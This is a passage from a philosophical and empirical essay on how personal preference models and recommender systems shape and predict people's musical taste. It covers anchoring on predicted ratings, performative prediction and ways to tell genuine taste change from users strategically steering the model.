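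Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but people also had an ordinary reason to switch to taking both boxes. When the AI predicted "both boxes", taking only Box B won nothing, while taking both won a dollar each round. More surprisingly, nearly a third were still taking only Box B at the end.

These experiments concern money, and participants rarely reported preferring one option to the other. They suggest how Ana's model could influence her without showing any number. If she believes that it already knows she will love a song, she may take her reaction as settled and listen for the pleasure she expects. Her brother could have the same effect. When Naito and Shirado described situations such as a job application to 303 people, participants gave up an option in 36.6% of cases when a human expert had made a prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 10.6% when nobody had.

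### The person who does the opposite

Ben hates having his taste predicted. When a screen tells him whether he will like a song, he says the opposite, so no yes-or-no prediction he sees can come true.

The philosopher Michael Scriven went further in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), arguing that hiding the prediction doesn't help if the person knows everything the predictor knows. Ben could work out what the predictor must have concluded and then do the opposite. This is known as the paradox of predictability, because Ben seems unpredictable even if his behaviour follows strict laws.

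David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes both sides have enough time to finish their calculations, which may be impossible. To predict Ben, the predictor has to work through Ben's reasoning, including his attempt to work out the prediction, and Ben has to work through the predictor's reasoning, including its attempt to work out his. Given enough time, either might finish working through the reasoning of an opponent whose calculations were limited, but it doesn't follow that both can finish.

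Nobody can truthfully tell Ben what he is about to say, but this doesn't show that his behaviour is free or uncaused. A very short computer program can read a prediction and print the opposite, and anyone who has seen the program knows what it will print in response to each one. Somebody who knows Ben equally well can write "he will say he dislikes it" in a sealed envelope, show him a screen that says he will like the song, and be right every time.

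A personal model can therefore be a reliable imitation of someone who would defy it, as long as the test keeps its predictions hidden. Abe and colleagues compared their system's predictions with ratings that people had already given, so defiance couldn't affect the result. If an engineer tested a model of Ben by showing him its predictions, the model would score zero however well it had learned his taste. His answers would also be useless for training, because they would depend only on the prediction he saw, not on the song.

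### Predictions that survive being announced

Economists had met the same problem with public forecasts. If an official forecasts a high price for wheat, farmers may plant more of it and bring the price down. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that accurate public forecasts can still be possible. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a forecast that comes true after they react.

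Under fairly mild conditions, there must be a prediction that is still correct after the person sees it. Suppose Ana rates songs from 1 to 5, and her rating of a song depends on the prediction she sees, but a small change in the prediction never makes her rating jump. Her rating can't be below a prediction of 1 or above a prediction of 5. So as the prediction rises smoothly from 1 to 5, her rating starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and at some point the two must be equal.

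Even a contrary person can be predicted correctly this way. If Ben rates an item 6 − *m* when he sees a prediction of *m*, he gives 2 when he sees 4 and 5 when he sees 1, but he gives 3 when he sees 3, so that prediction is correct. He can defy every prediction only if his rating jumps somewhere as the prediction changes gradually, for example because he always stays at least a whole point away from the prediction. When he can answer only yes or no, every change is a jump, which is why he could defy every prediction in that case.

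Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a self-confirming forecast exists, but did not prove that anyone will find it. Most engineers don't know how Ana reacts to predictions, so they retrain the model on her latest ratings and hope it improves.

### Retraining on ratings the model has influenced

Suppose that Ana's true liking for jazz records averages *t*. The model predicts *m* and shows her the number, and her rating *r* ends up a fraction *a* of the way from her true liking to the prediction:

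*r* = (1 − *a*)*t* + *a* × *m*

Engineers then retrain the model so that it predicts *r* for the next jazz records. Its error was *m* − *t*, and its new error is:

*r* − *t* = *a*(*m* − *t*)

So each retraining multiplies the error by *a*, and after *n* retrainings it is *a*ⁿ times its original size. If Ana's true liking is 4, the model first predicts 2 and *a* is 0.35, as in the experiment with jokes, she gives the first records 3.3. The model then predicts 3.3 and she gives 3.75, then it predicts 3.75 and she gives 3.91. Anchoring slows the model down, but it gets close to the truth after a few rounds. Other values of *a* have different results:

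- If *a* is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks steadily.
- If *a* is between −1 and 0, Ana pushes back a little against what she sees. The predictions are too high and too low by turns, but they miss by less each time.
- If *a* is exactly −1, they go on missing by the same amount in alternate directions. Ben's 6 − *m* is an example, with a true liking of 3.
- If *a* is below −1 or above 1, the error grows until it reaches the end of the rating scale.
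- If *a* is exactly 1, Ana repeats whatever she sees, and every prediction confirms itself.

The last case is the worst because it looks like success. Engineers never see *t*, so they can compare the prediction only with the rating, and that gap is 1 − *a* times the true error. With *a* at 0.35, a model that is wrong by 2 points appears to be wrong by 1.3. With *a* at 1, it appears to be perfect, and engineers can't learn what Ana likes from further ratings, since she would give the same ratings whatever her taste.

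Computer scientists call such loops performative prediction, after a 2020 paper of that title by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues. They define a model as performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own predictions help to produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how engineers measure error, repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. For Ana's ratings and squared error, "weakly enough" means that *a* is between −1 and 1, and the only stable prediction in that range is her true liking. When *a* is 1, every prediction is stable, so a prediction's stability is no evidence that it matches her true liking.

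Slower learning can help with people who overreact. If the model moves only a fraction α of the way towards each new rating, every round multiplies its error by 1 − α(1 − *a*). When *a* is −1.5, full retraining (α = 1) makes the error grow by half each round, while an α of 0.5 shrinks it to a quarter. When *a* is 1, the multiplier is 1 whatever α is, so slower learning doesn't help.

An engineer who knew *a* could also undo the anchoring, unless *a* is 1, by calculating the true liking as (*r* − *a* × *m*)/(1 − *a*). In *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues explored this kind of correction, with an algorithm that adjusts ratings after people submit them. But predictions influence some people more than others. In the experiment with jokes, the correlation between the shift in the prediction and the shift in the rating ranged from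 −0.27 for one person to 0.87 for another, though some of that spread must be noise. If predictions don't influence Ana and she gives a 4 after seeing a 2, a correction that assumes an *a* of 0.35 will turn her 4 into 5.1, which is above the top of the scale. It is safer to collect some ratings without showing a prediction.

All of this assumes that *t* doesn't change. Suppose instead that seeing a prediction of 2 lowers Ana's liking for jazz from 4 to 3.3, and she reports this honestly. Her first rating and the model's next prediction are the same as before, but now the prediction of 3.3 is correct and nothing pulls her back towards 4. The model has become accurate partly by changing her. We can't tell from a single round of ratings whether her taste changed or only her rating did.

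### What people hear and what they like

The formula also assumes that Ana hears the jazz records. A service that predicts she will give jazz a 2 is unlikely to play her any, so she may never get to correct the mistake. Recommendations can affect her taste in this way even if she never sees the predicted rating.

Even a correct model can narrow the range of music a listener hears. Suppose she likes 80% of ballads and 60% of jazz records, and a music service is designed to play as many songs she likes as possible. An even mixture would please her 70% of the time and ballads alone 80%, so the service plays only ballads. Her taste hasn't narrowed, because she still likes the same range of music, but someone who saw only her listening history would think she had lost interest in jazz.

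The clearest evidence on consumption comes from *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), a field experiment at Spotify by David Holtz and colleagues. Some users received podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, while others received podcasts that were popular in their demographic group. The personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 28.9%. They also made each person's listening 11.5% less diverse on average, but users differed more from one another, so listening across all users became 6.0% more diverse. Because both groups received recommendations, the experiment can't show whether people would have explored more without any. Changes also appeared in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't touched, which suggests that recommendations can affect what people later choose for themselves.

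Listening on Spotify shows a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that listening driven by recommendations was less diverse than listening users chose themselves. As people's listening became more diverse over time, they relied less on the algorithm. This correlation could run in either causal direction, since people who become curious about unfamiliar music will probably start searching for it.

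Other studies found different effects. *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), by Tien Nguyen and colleagues, followed users of the film site MovieLens. The range of films the site recommended shrank slightly over time, but it shrank less for people who watched the recommended films than for those who ignored them. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2019), by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar, reports an experiment at a large North American retailer in which recommendations made total sales less diverse, the reverse of the Spotify result. Individual shoppers' purchases did not necessarily become less diverse too. The effect of recommendation on range therefore depends on the algorithm, on what people would have found without it, and on whether one counts a person's range or the public's.

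Very little of this evidence concerns liking. An exception is *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2024) by Lorenzo Porcaro, Emilia Gómez and Carlos Castillo. For 12 weeks, they sent daily recommendations of varied electronic music to 110 people who had not known or liked the genre much beforehand. The participants became more open to listening to the genre, and their preconceptions about it weakened. Openness isn't quite the same as liking, and people who have agreed to spend 12 weeks on a genre may feel they ought to come to like it. But the study makes it plausible that deliberately varied recommendations can widen a person's taste, and suggests that the narrowing in other studies comes at least partly from what the designers were trying to maximise.

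### Are the resulting tastes authentic?

A narrower playlist matters more if people wouldn't want it on reflection, and *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) argues that they often wouldn't. Brown starts from Frankfurt's idea that people are true to themselves when they act on desires they endorse. He or she points out that most services learn from clicks and viewing time, which are weak evidence of endorsement. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, been caught by a flashy image, hated it, or looked away because their spouse was talking. In each case, the service may show them more videos like it. If Ana plays the syrupy ballad every evening and wishes she could stop, the service will find her more syrupy ballads.

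Brown cites an experiment on digital addiction in which people could set hard-to-override limits on their phone use. Though they weren't paid to, 78% set limits and kept them to the end, and screen time fell by 16%. This is good evidence that people use their phones more than they want to. It doesn't show that they want to like different things, since someone might want to spend less time on music and still be happy with the music.

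The objection is also to the data rather than modelling itself. A service could ask Ana which of her likings she is glad to have and give those more weight. Brown recommends something like this, through surveys, a choice of algorithms, or recommenders that users can talk to. But Brown admits that many people ignore the controls they already have.

Brown also argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify had suggested a playlist it called "sapphic", and came to realise that she was bisexual. *Taste and the algorithm* (Arielli, 2018) similarly compares streaming platforms to tools of introspection, because they can show people patterns in their choices that they had never noticed. Ana might learn from her model that she nearly always loves songs in which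 the drums come in late, and then look for more of them.

Such discoveries can be false. In one of Brown's invented cases, Farah thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts meant for conservative ones. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her conservative relatives, but the service was mostly responding to the neighbourhood she lives in. Brown therefore wants services to explain what they mean by "users like you". The problem is serious for taste too, because predictions for someone with few ratings are based mostly on other people's ratings. If Ana is told that she will love a picture and treats this as a discovery about herself, she may only be learning what most people like.

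The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to accepting an algorithm's answer about one's own mind without thinking, because that leaves the algorithm to make up one's mind. Doyle doesn't object to weighing the answer along with other evidence. Brown argues that House did not simply defer, because she treated the recommendations as raising a question and then answered it herself. This seems right, and it fits Moran's distinction between predicting a verdict and reaching one. But the anchoring experiments make the distinction harder to apply in practice, since the sitcom's viewers presumably thought they were making up their own minds.

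### Who does the exploring?

The philosopher Anthony Cross is more worried about aesthetic autonomy. He argues that people who rely too much on recommendations explore less, judge less for themselves and get less satisfaction from art. His main reason is that the most popular services aim to captivate their users. They recommend things that are attractive at first and take little effort, and this gradually reshapes people's "aesthetic personalities" in ways that tie them to the service, even if nobody intends it. Graff (2025) makes a similar point about social media in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, arguing that algorithms can lead people to act for reasons unconnected to anything they care about, even if no one is trying to manipulate them.

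The Spotify experiment supports Cross on exploration, at least for podcasts and for recommendations that aim only to increase listening. His claim about satisfaction is harder to assess. The MovieLens users who followed recommendations gave higher ratings than those who didn't, which seems to count against him. But MovieLens shows people predicted ratings, so anchoring may explain some of the difference.

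In terms of autonomy, Ana resembles Brandon, the museum visitor who never leaves the audio tour. If the service picks every song, she can still judge each one for herself, but she never decides what to listen to. That is a real loss if choosing is part of what makes an aesthetic life good. The likings she ends up with can still be her own, though. They pass Christman's test as easily as tastes she picked up from the radio if she would not have resisted the way they developed had she paid attention to it.

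The radio is also a fairer comparison than an ideal listener who explores freely. Arielli points out that people have always depended on critics and other tastemakers, and that access to the works these tastemakers recommended used to be a privilege of those with money and education. Ana's brother owns forty records, most of them ballads. Her service has millions of songs, including Georgian choirs that nobody she knows has mentioned, and she could hardly find them by herself.

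A service could also let her explore without losing much. In the example of ballads and jazz, playing jazz one time in ten would lower the share of songs she likes from 80% to 78%. In return, she would keep hearing jazz, and the model could detect it if she came to like jazz more. A service that counts only tonight's listening has no reason to accept even that small loss, which is an example of what Cross complains about.

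Giving Ana full control wouldn't necessarily be better. Brown acknowledges that if House's services had always asked her what she wanted to hear first, House would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown suggests that services tell users what they have detected and ask whether they would like more of it. Ana could then turn down the jazz, but she would know the service had predicted she might like it.

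## Can a real change of taste be told apart from a strategic one?

Over the next year, genres that Ana used to ignore, mostly jazz, grow from 10% of her listening to 30%. She may have come to like them, or she may be sick of ballads and playing jazz so that her streaming service will recommend something else. If her taste has really changed, the change will remain even when showing it can't improve her recommendations, but nobody can tell from her listening history whether it would.

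### Range of liking and range of listening

When people say that Ana's taste has widened, they may mean that she likes more kinds of music or only that she plays more kinds. To measure liking, someone could play her five unfamiliar records from each of ten genres and count the genres in which her average rating is at least 3.5. Call that count *L*. To measure listening, write *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on for the share of her time that goes to each genre, and calculate:

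*C* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

If she divides her time equally among three genres, *C* is 3. It falls towards 1 as a single genre takes over.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In January, Ana likes ballads, dance music and folk, and gives each a third of her time, so *L* and *C* are both 3. By December she also likes jazz and Georgian choral singing, but a new job leaves her exhausted in the evenings. She now spends 80% of her time on ballads and 5% on each of the other four. *L* has risen to 5, while *C* has fallen to about 1.5.

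People also choose more variety than they enjoy. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switched to other things even when they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. They later judged the varied sequences more favourably, although they had enjoyed them less at the time. So Ana may have chosen jazz just because she thinks an evening should have some variety, and not because her taste has changed or because she wants to steer the model.

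The number of genres a person reports liking also depends on which genres the survey lists. An American survey of arts participation listed 14 kinds of music in 1982, 20 in 1992, 21 in 2002 and 14 in 2008. Rossman and Peterson (2015), in *The Instability of Omnivorous Cultural Taste Over Time*, therefore compared the years mainly on the ten genres that appeared every time. *L* also depends on the list of genres, and it would miss a taste that had widened a great deal within ballads.

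### Two Anas with the same record

Ana might play jazz because she has come to like it. Or she might not care for it, but believe that playing it will lead the service to classify her as an adventurous listener and stop sending her the same forty ballads. If *u* is her enjoyment of a jazz record, *b* is what she expects to gain later from having played it, and *s* is her enjoyment of the ballad she could play instead, then in both cases she will choose jazz whenever *u* + *b* is greater than *s*.

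| | Enjoyment of jazz (*u*) | Expected later gain (*b*) | Total for jazz | Enjoyment of the ballad (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana who likes jazz | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ana who is steering | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Both versions play the jazz record every time the service offers them the pair, so watching them for another year would only show more identical plays.

Real people are less consistent, and one might hope that the steering Ana's lapses would give her away. A standard model of choice adds some randomness to each option. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, use it to describe how people choose between, for example, a bus and a car. Applied to Ana, it gives the probability that she plays the jazz record as

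1 / (1 + e^(−(*u* + *b* − *s*)/θ)),

where θ measures how random her choices are. If θ is 0.1, both versions choose jazz 73% of the time. Their lapses show how far *u* + *b* exceeds *s*, but not how much of the total is enjoyment.

This problem is easier than the one Armstrong and Mindermann posed, which remains even for an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The two Anas would behave differently in some situations, but her listening history happens to contain none of them.

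*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar difficulty in chatbots, where the same conversations can fit several different histories of what a user wanted and when it changed. To avoid this, its software first decides how a simulated user's preferences will change and then writes six months of conversation to match, so the right answer is known in advance. All 25 language models tested tended to fall back on the preference that the user had outgrown. Adding one sentence that stated the change helped two of the newest models a good deal. Ana could supply a sentence like that whether her taste had really changed or she was steering.

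Without further evidence, an observer can only guess whether a change of taste is real. Li and colleagues also collected data that suggest how often real preferences change. They asked 160 people to describe a new experience they had planned and to name six preferences it might affect. People rated the six before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure is probably too high for preferences in general, because some of the change must be random and people had picked the preferences they thought most likely to change.

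Suppose that 17.5% of listeners like Ana have really come to like jazz, and that a tenth of the others play it only to steer the service's recommendations. If both groups have the same listening history, the chance that a listener with that history really likes jazz is 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.0825), or 68%. If half of the others are steering, the chance is only 30%. Ana's listening history alone isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

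### Switching off the recording

Separating enjoyment from steering requires changing one while holding the other fixed. The incentive to steer, *b*, is easier to change. If Ana believes that the service records nothing on Tuesdays, she has nothing to gain that day by playing jazz she doesn't enjoy. She will still choose jazz if she enjoys it more than ballads (0.6 against 0.5), but will go back to ballads if she was steering and enjoys jazz less (0.2 against 0.5).

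A real person may be doing some of each. Suppose the unfamiliar genres take up these shares of Ana's listening:

| | A year ago | Now | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the service records her | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| When it doesn't | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

Two points of the 20-point rise remain when she has nothing to gain, so they look like a real change of taste. The other 18 appear only when she thinks the service is recording her, so they look strategic.

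That subtraction is only as good as its assumptions:

- Ana believes that Tuesdays really are unrecorded. If she suspects a hidden log, she will steer on Tuesdays too, and her steering will look like taste.
- She has the same music to choose from on both kinds of evening, and is in much the same mood and company. A private mode that also resets her recommendations might offer her hardly any jazz.
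- Only steering depends on the recording. If she is also embarrassed by her ballads and hides them from the log, the 18 points include the embarrassment.
- What she plays on one evening doesn't affect what she wants on another.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold. Suppose the service records half of her listening, and that she would now like 20% of all her music to come from the unfamiliar genres. If steering raises their share of the recorded half to 30%, she needs only 10% in the unrecorded half to reach 20% overall. The test would then find no real change, although her appetite for these genres had doubled. An engineer could reduce this problem by leaving a few weeks between recorded and unrecorded periods.

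The counts are also small. If each percentage comes from 200 songs, the real change is the difference between 20 songs and 24. That is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be chance. The strategic part is 18 points, with a standard error of about 5, so it is much less likely to be chance.

Researchers have run a similar test with human onlookers instead of a model. *The Impact of Private versus Public Consumption on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (Ratner and Kahn, 2002) reports three experiments in which people chose more variety when others would scrutinise their choices than when they chose in private. People expected others to think better of them for choosing variety. Berger and Heath's students likewise avoided junk food only when others were watching. These experiments didn't follow how public and private choices developed over a year, but their results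 are another reason to distrust a widening of taste that appears only on the record.

### Telling some people and not others

Researchers could instead leave the recording on and tell only a randomly chosen group that a model is learning from their choices. Cen and colleagues did a version of this by promising personal recommendations to half of their participants. Their experiment lasted two short sessions, so it could detect steering but not a lasting change of taste. To detect both, researchers would have to follow the two groups for months. Any widening of choices in the uninformed group would suggest a real change of taste, while any extra widening in the informed group would suggest a strategic one.

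That would be awkward to run on a working service. If the service really doesn't model the uninformed half, they will hear different music from the others, and if it does, the researchers have deceived them. Cen and colleagues avoided this difference by having their player choose every song at random, but few people would accept random songs for a year.

Many people will also assume that a model is watching them, whatever they are told. Suppose 60% of the uninformed group and 90% of the informed group believe it, and everyone who believes it plays 18 points more unfamiliar music as a result. The groups will differ by only 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points. Researchers could recover the 18 by asking people what they believed and dividing 5.4 by 0.3, as long as the announcement affected listening only through that belief.

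Researchers can also miss steering if they look only at the average effect. Ben's service treats playing ballads as the sign of a dance fan, so he skips ballads he likes in order to keep getting choral music. That makes his listening narrower, while Ana may be making hers wider. If half of a group adds 18 points and the other half subtracts 18, random disclosure will show no effect on average, even though everyone is steering. Researchers would have to check whether the informed group had become more spread out.

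Somebody could test Ana alone by tossing a coin each evening to decide whether the service records her, and telling her the result. After forty evenings, they could compare about twenty recorded evenings with about twenty unrecorded ones.

### Making the choice cost something

Ana gives up nothing by pressing "like" on a jazz record, so she will do it freely even if her change of taste is strategic. It seems natural to trust her more if she gives something up for jazz.

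Araldo and colleagues imagine a government that pays people to choose greener options, such as public transport, and sets each payment according to the kind of person it takes them for. Earlier work often assumed that someone who wanted a higher payment could simply report a false profile. If the government learns from behaviour instead, an impostor has to keep acting like someone else and giving up what they would rather do, which Araldo and colleagues call the cost of manipulation. They prove a limit on how much an impostor can gain, and this limit is stricter when the profiles are harder to tell apart. They tested the idea in simulations based on journeys in London, but did not observe people who were trying to cheat.

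But raising the price of jazz doesn't by itself tell the two Anas apart. Each gains 0.1 by choosing jazz over the ballad, so both will stop choosing it if the price goes above 0.1. The most an Ana will pay measures how much she wants to play jazz, whatever her reason.

A price is more useful if the observer can say how much steering could possibly be worth. If Ana pays *c* to hear jazz instead of a ballad, then *u* + *b* must be greater than *s* + *c*, and so:

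*u* > *s* + *c* − *b*

Suppose the ballad is worth 0.5 to her, she pays 0.3 for the jazz, and the value of better recommendations, *b*, can't be more than 0.4. Then she must value hearing the jazz at more than 0.4. But the limit on *b* is hard to know. Treiman and colleagues found that people gave up money to teach an AI fairness, even when only others would face that AI, so some people may pay more to influence a model than an observer would expect.

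A simpler test would be to let her spend the money where the service can't see it. If she pays cash for a seat at a jazz club and goes alone, she can't be doing it to steer the service. She might still be going for the company, or so she can mention it at work.

### Unfamiliar records and a long gap

Ana could convincingly fake a taste for jazz using five famous albums. To test her, a researcher could take twenty jazz records she has never heard, mix them with other music, and remove the names. Ana would rate them all twice, some weeks apart. If she likes jazz, she should like some of the jazz records more than others, and her two sets of ratings should roughly agree. A careless steerer who gives 4.5 to anything with a saxophone will show no preferences among the jazz records.

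A careful steerer could do better, because a person can often tell which jazz records are good without enjoying any of them. Beginners may also do badly on the test even when their new taste is real. If Ana really likes one pianist but hasn't yet come to like other jazz, she may dislike most of the twenty. Experiments on personal models routinely use new items, but to test the model's accuracy rather than the person's sincerity.

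Another test is to delete the model, tell Ana, and see what she plays afterwards. This follows from the definition of a real change, but the timing matters. If she was playing jazz only to steer the model, she no longer has a reason to, and jazz's share of her plays should drop from 30% to about 12% almost at once. If she liked jazz and is getting bored with it, the share should decline over weeks or months. Someone who checked only after a year and found 12% couldn't tell a strategy from a real liking that had faded. It would also help to follow some people whose models were still running, since tastes change anyway.

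The closest researchers have come to testing this is the return visit in Treiman and colleagues' studies. People who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after they knew the training was over. So the lack of a sudden drop in a behavior when the training ends doesn't prove that a change of taste is real either.

If Ana played jazz to steer the model and still plays it after the model has gone, she may be acting from habit. She puts on the same playlist at seven o'clock because she always does, and she would hardly notice if her brother swapped it for something else. In that case her taste hasn't changed. But two years of jazz may also have taught her to hear what the players are doing, so that she now looks forward to it. Her liking is then real even though it began as a strategy, because "strategic" describes why she made certain choices and "real" describes what she likes now.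 To tell the habit from the liking, a friend could take away the playlist and see whether she goes looking for jazz.

### Asking her about the music

Asking Ana what she likes about a particular record seems simpler than arranging all these experiments. C. Thi Nguyen's *Debunking Taste* gives some support to asking. He has been persuaded before that his professed affection for a band came from peer pressure, and then saw how shallow the affection was. He doubts that anyone could talk him out of his love of Beethoven's late string quartets this way, because it comes from close attention to the music. If Ana can say what the bass player does behind the second solo, and why the record would be worse without it, she has listened more closely than steering requires.

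Ana could still be a well-informed steerer who noticed the bass but didn't enjoy it. Someone who loves a record may also have nothing to say about it. The choice blindness experiments in effect tested this method, and the results were discouraging, because people readily explained choices they hadn't made. Asking for reasons is a better test of whether Ana has paid attention than of whether she likes jazz.

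Someone could also tell Ana how the change came about and see whether she still stands by it. Suppose her history shows that she began to play jazz the week the service moved it to the top of her screen. She may say she is glad it did. This test is meant to catch changes that somebody or something else produced in her without her noticing. It doesn't detect strategy, because if Ana were playing jazz to steer the service, she would already know why and readily say so.

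Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the problem with such changes is covert influence. An influence is covert if it would no longer explain a person's preference once the person knew about it. His example, borrowed from Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of an ice cream advertisement during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because ice cream is nice. If the manager tells them about the frames, they may find their own reasons for wanting it, or they may reject the desire as a trick. Either way, the frames no longer explain a desire they sincerely hold.

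An influence that Ana merely hadn't thought about isn't covert in this sense. She may have forgotten that a friend introduced her to jazz, but being reminded would change nothing. Colburn needs this distinction because people acquire most of their preferences without thinking about how.

His account also shows a limit of the test. If Ana endorses her love of jazz after hearing about the screen, she has made a new judgment with new information. Her endorsement is good evidence that the liking is hers from now on, but it doesn't show that the liking was hers last week. She may also defend it only because she doesn't want to look easily led.

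### Sour grapes

So far Ana's taste has seemed to widen, but suppose instead that her service stops playing jazz because ballads please her most often. After a few months she tells her brother that jazz is just people showing off, and that she never liked it much. She avoids it on unrecorded evenings too. She isn't trying to influence anyone, and by the tests of private choice her taste has really narrowed.

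Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, which Elster calls an adaptive preference. Elster was criticizing the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he wouldn't get them. A music service that measures its success by Ana's satisfaction has the same problem, because its decision to stop playing jazz looks correct once she no longer likes jazz.

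Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit what they can have. If Ana is about to spend a year on a remote island with only her brother's forty records to listen to, she might set out to learn to enjoy them. Elster sees nothing wrong with that. But both Ana and the fox end up with wants that fit their options, so he needs to explain how the two cases differ.

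Colburn finds three answers in Elster's work and rejects them all. Elster says that adaptive preferences come from a purely causal process, but presumably causes also produce deliberate plans. He says that the process goes on behind the person's back, but so does getting hungry, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. He also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about preferences shape a planned character. Colburn replies with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's case of a woman whose upbringing taught her to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. That wish may itself be sour grapes, formed because she had so few other options.

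Colburn answers that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, while the planner's doesn't. The fox can't keep believing that the grapes are sour if he thinks he believes it only because they are out of reach. Ana, on her island, can say why she is learning to love those forty records and keep doing it.

Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. As Colburn explains it, the fox thinks less of these particular grapes without changing his mind about what makes grapes good. Ana would be like the fox if she called every jazz record showing off but still admired long, difficult solos in folk music. Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, warns that even people who deliberately train themselves to want less may lose some of their autonomy if they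 do it because they are oppressed.

The service could test Ana's contempt for jazz by telling her that jazz will be easy to find again and asking her about it before she has played any. If her contempt disappears at the news, she probably held it because jazz was gone. If she still finds jazz tedious after a few weeks of good records, her taste has probably narrowed for reasons of her own. The service needs to ask before she starts listening because several weeks of jazz could create a new liking as easily as restore an old one.

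### Snobs

A snob is a harder case than a steerer because a snob's admiration is usually sincere. The philosopher Matthew Kieran argues that snobs go wrong by valuing things mainly for the social standing they bring. Suppose Ana's new colleagues all admire jazz, and she finds herself admiring it too. She may really enjoy playing an album they would approve of, and enjoy it just as much when she is alone. Her choices would then stay the same if they were no longer being recorded.

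A better test would be whether she enjoyed jazz less after hearing that her colleagues had come to think of it as bland background music. Nguyen tells a similar story about himself. His immigrant parents gave him an education in classical music so that he could pass among the elite, but when he reached an expensive university, he found that the elite had moved on to free jazz and obscure house music. A snob would have switched to those genres too. But learning something about music can also change how people hear it, and it isn't snobbish to be put off a song by an advertisement that uses it. The test would need several changes of fashion to be convincing.

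On another account, snobs sincerely try to judge music but underrate whatever they associate with people of a lower class. This suggests looking at what Ana has stopped liking as well as what she has started to like. If she began to find country music crude in the same month that she discovered jazz, and can't name a country record she has listened to since, her dislike of country is more suspicious than her liking for jazz.

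Nguyen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose Ana accepts that she came to love jazz because of her colleagues. She can hardly make herself stop enjoying a record, and if she hears something beautiful in it, how she came to listen to it doesn't remove that beauty. But her colleagues' influence can undermine her dismissal of country music, since she may have dismissed it without listening to any. Nguyen therefore suggests using such arguments to question what people dismiss rather than what they love.

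When a person's taste changes under modelling, there is some reason to be more suspicious of narrowing than of widening, because Ana has to hear jazz to come to enjoy it but can go off it without hearing any. That is a reason to examine her dislikes more closely, but not to believe every widening, since the steering Ana's recorded range widens without her enjoying anything new.

### Broad taste as a badge

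Broadening one's taste can also bring status. In *Changing Highbrow Taste*, Peterson and Kern (1996) compared Americans' answers to the arts survey in 1982 and 1992. They defined highbrows as people who liked both classical music and opera and chose one of them as their favourite. Only 10 of the highbrows in 1982, and 3 in 1992, said they liked no popular music of any kind, though the traditional picture implies that highbrows look down on everything else.

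Peterson and Kern measured breadth of taste by counting the genres people liked. Out of country, bluegrass, gospel, rock and blues, highbrows liked an average of 1.74 in 1982 and 2.23 in 1992, while everyone else went from 1.80 to 2.07. Highbrows had gone from liking slightly fewer of these genres than other people to liking slightly more. Peterson and Kern call them omnivores, meaning people who are open to appreciating everything, though they don't necessarily like it all.

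They speculate that broad taste had become a new mark of high status, because looking down on other people's music worked for an elite that kept to itself but works less well for managers who advance partly by showing respect for many cultures. If that is right, some of the people who ticked "bluegrass" may have done so because an open-minded person would. The survey recorded what people said they liked, so each such tick would raise *L* even if the person didn't enjoy bluegrass.

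The increase didn't last. Rossman and Peterson found that the typical respondent liked two of the ten genres listed in every survey in 1982, three in 1992, and two again in 2002 and 2008. Younger people replacing older ones can't explain this, because people born in almost every period reported their broadest taste in 1992. Rossman and Peterson conclude that broad taste was either a fad or an illusion produced by changes in the questionnaire.

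Even if it was a fad, it may have been sincere. People can take up bluegrass because it is fashionable, enjoy it for five years and drop it when their friends do. To test for sincerity, researchers would have needed to know what respondents played when nobody else would find out, or whether they could tell one bluegrass record from another. A personal model trained on the survey answers would have learned the fashion along with the taste. The same problem will affect Ana's model if her service publishes a yearly summary of her listening for her friends to see.

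### Someone who always feels watched

Nearly all these tests need some moment when Ana thinks her choices have no consequences. Suppose she believes that a model records everything she does, even when she is alone, and uses all of it to decide what she will be offered next. If nobody can persuade her otherwise, nobody can compare what she plays when she thinks it will affect those offers with what she plays when she thinks it won't.

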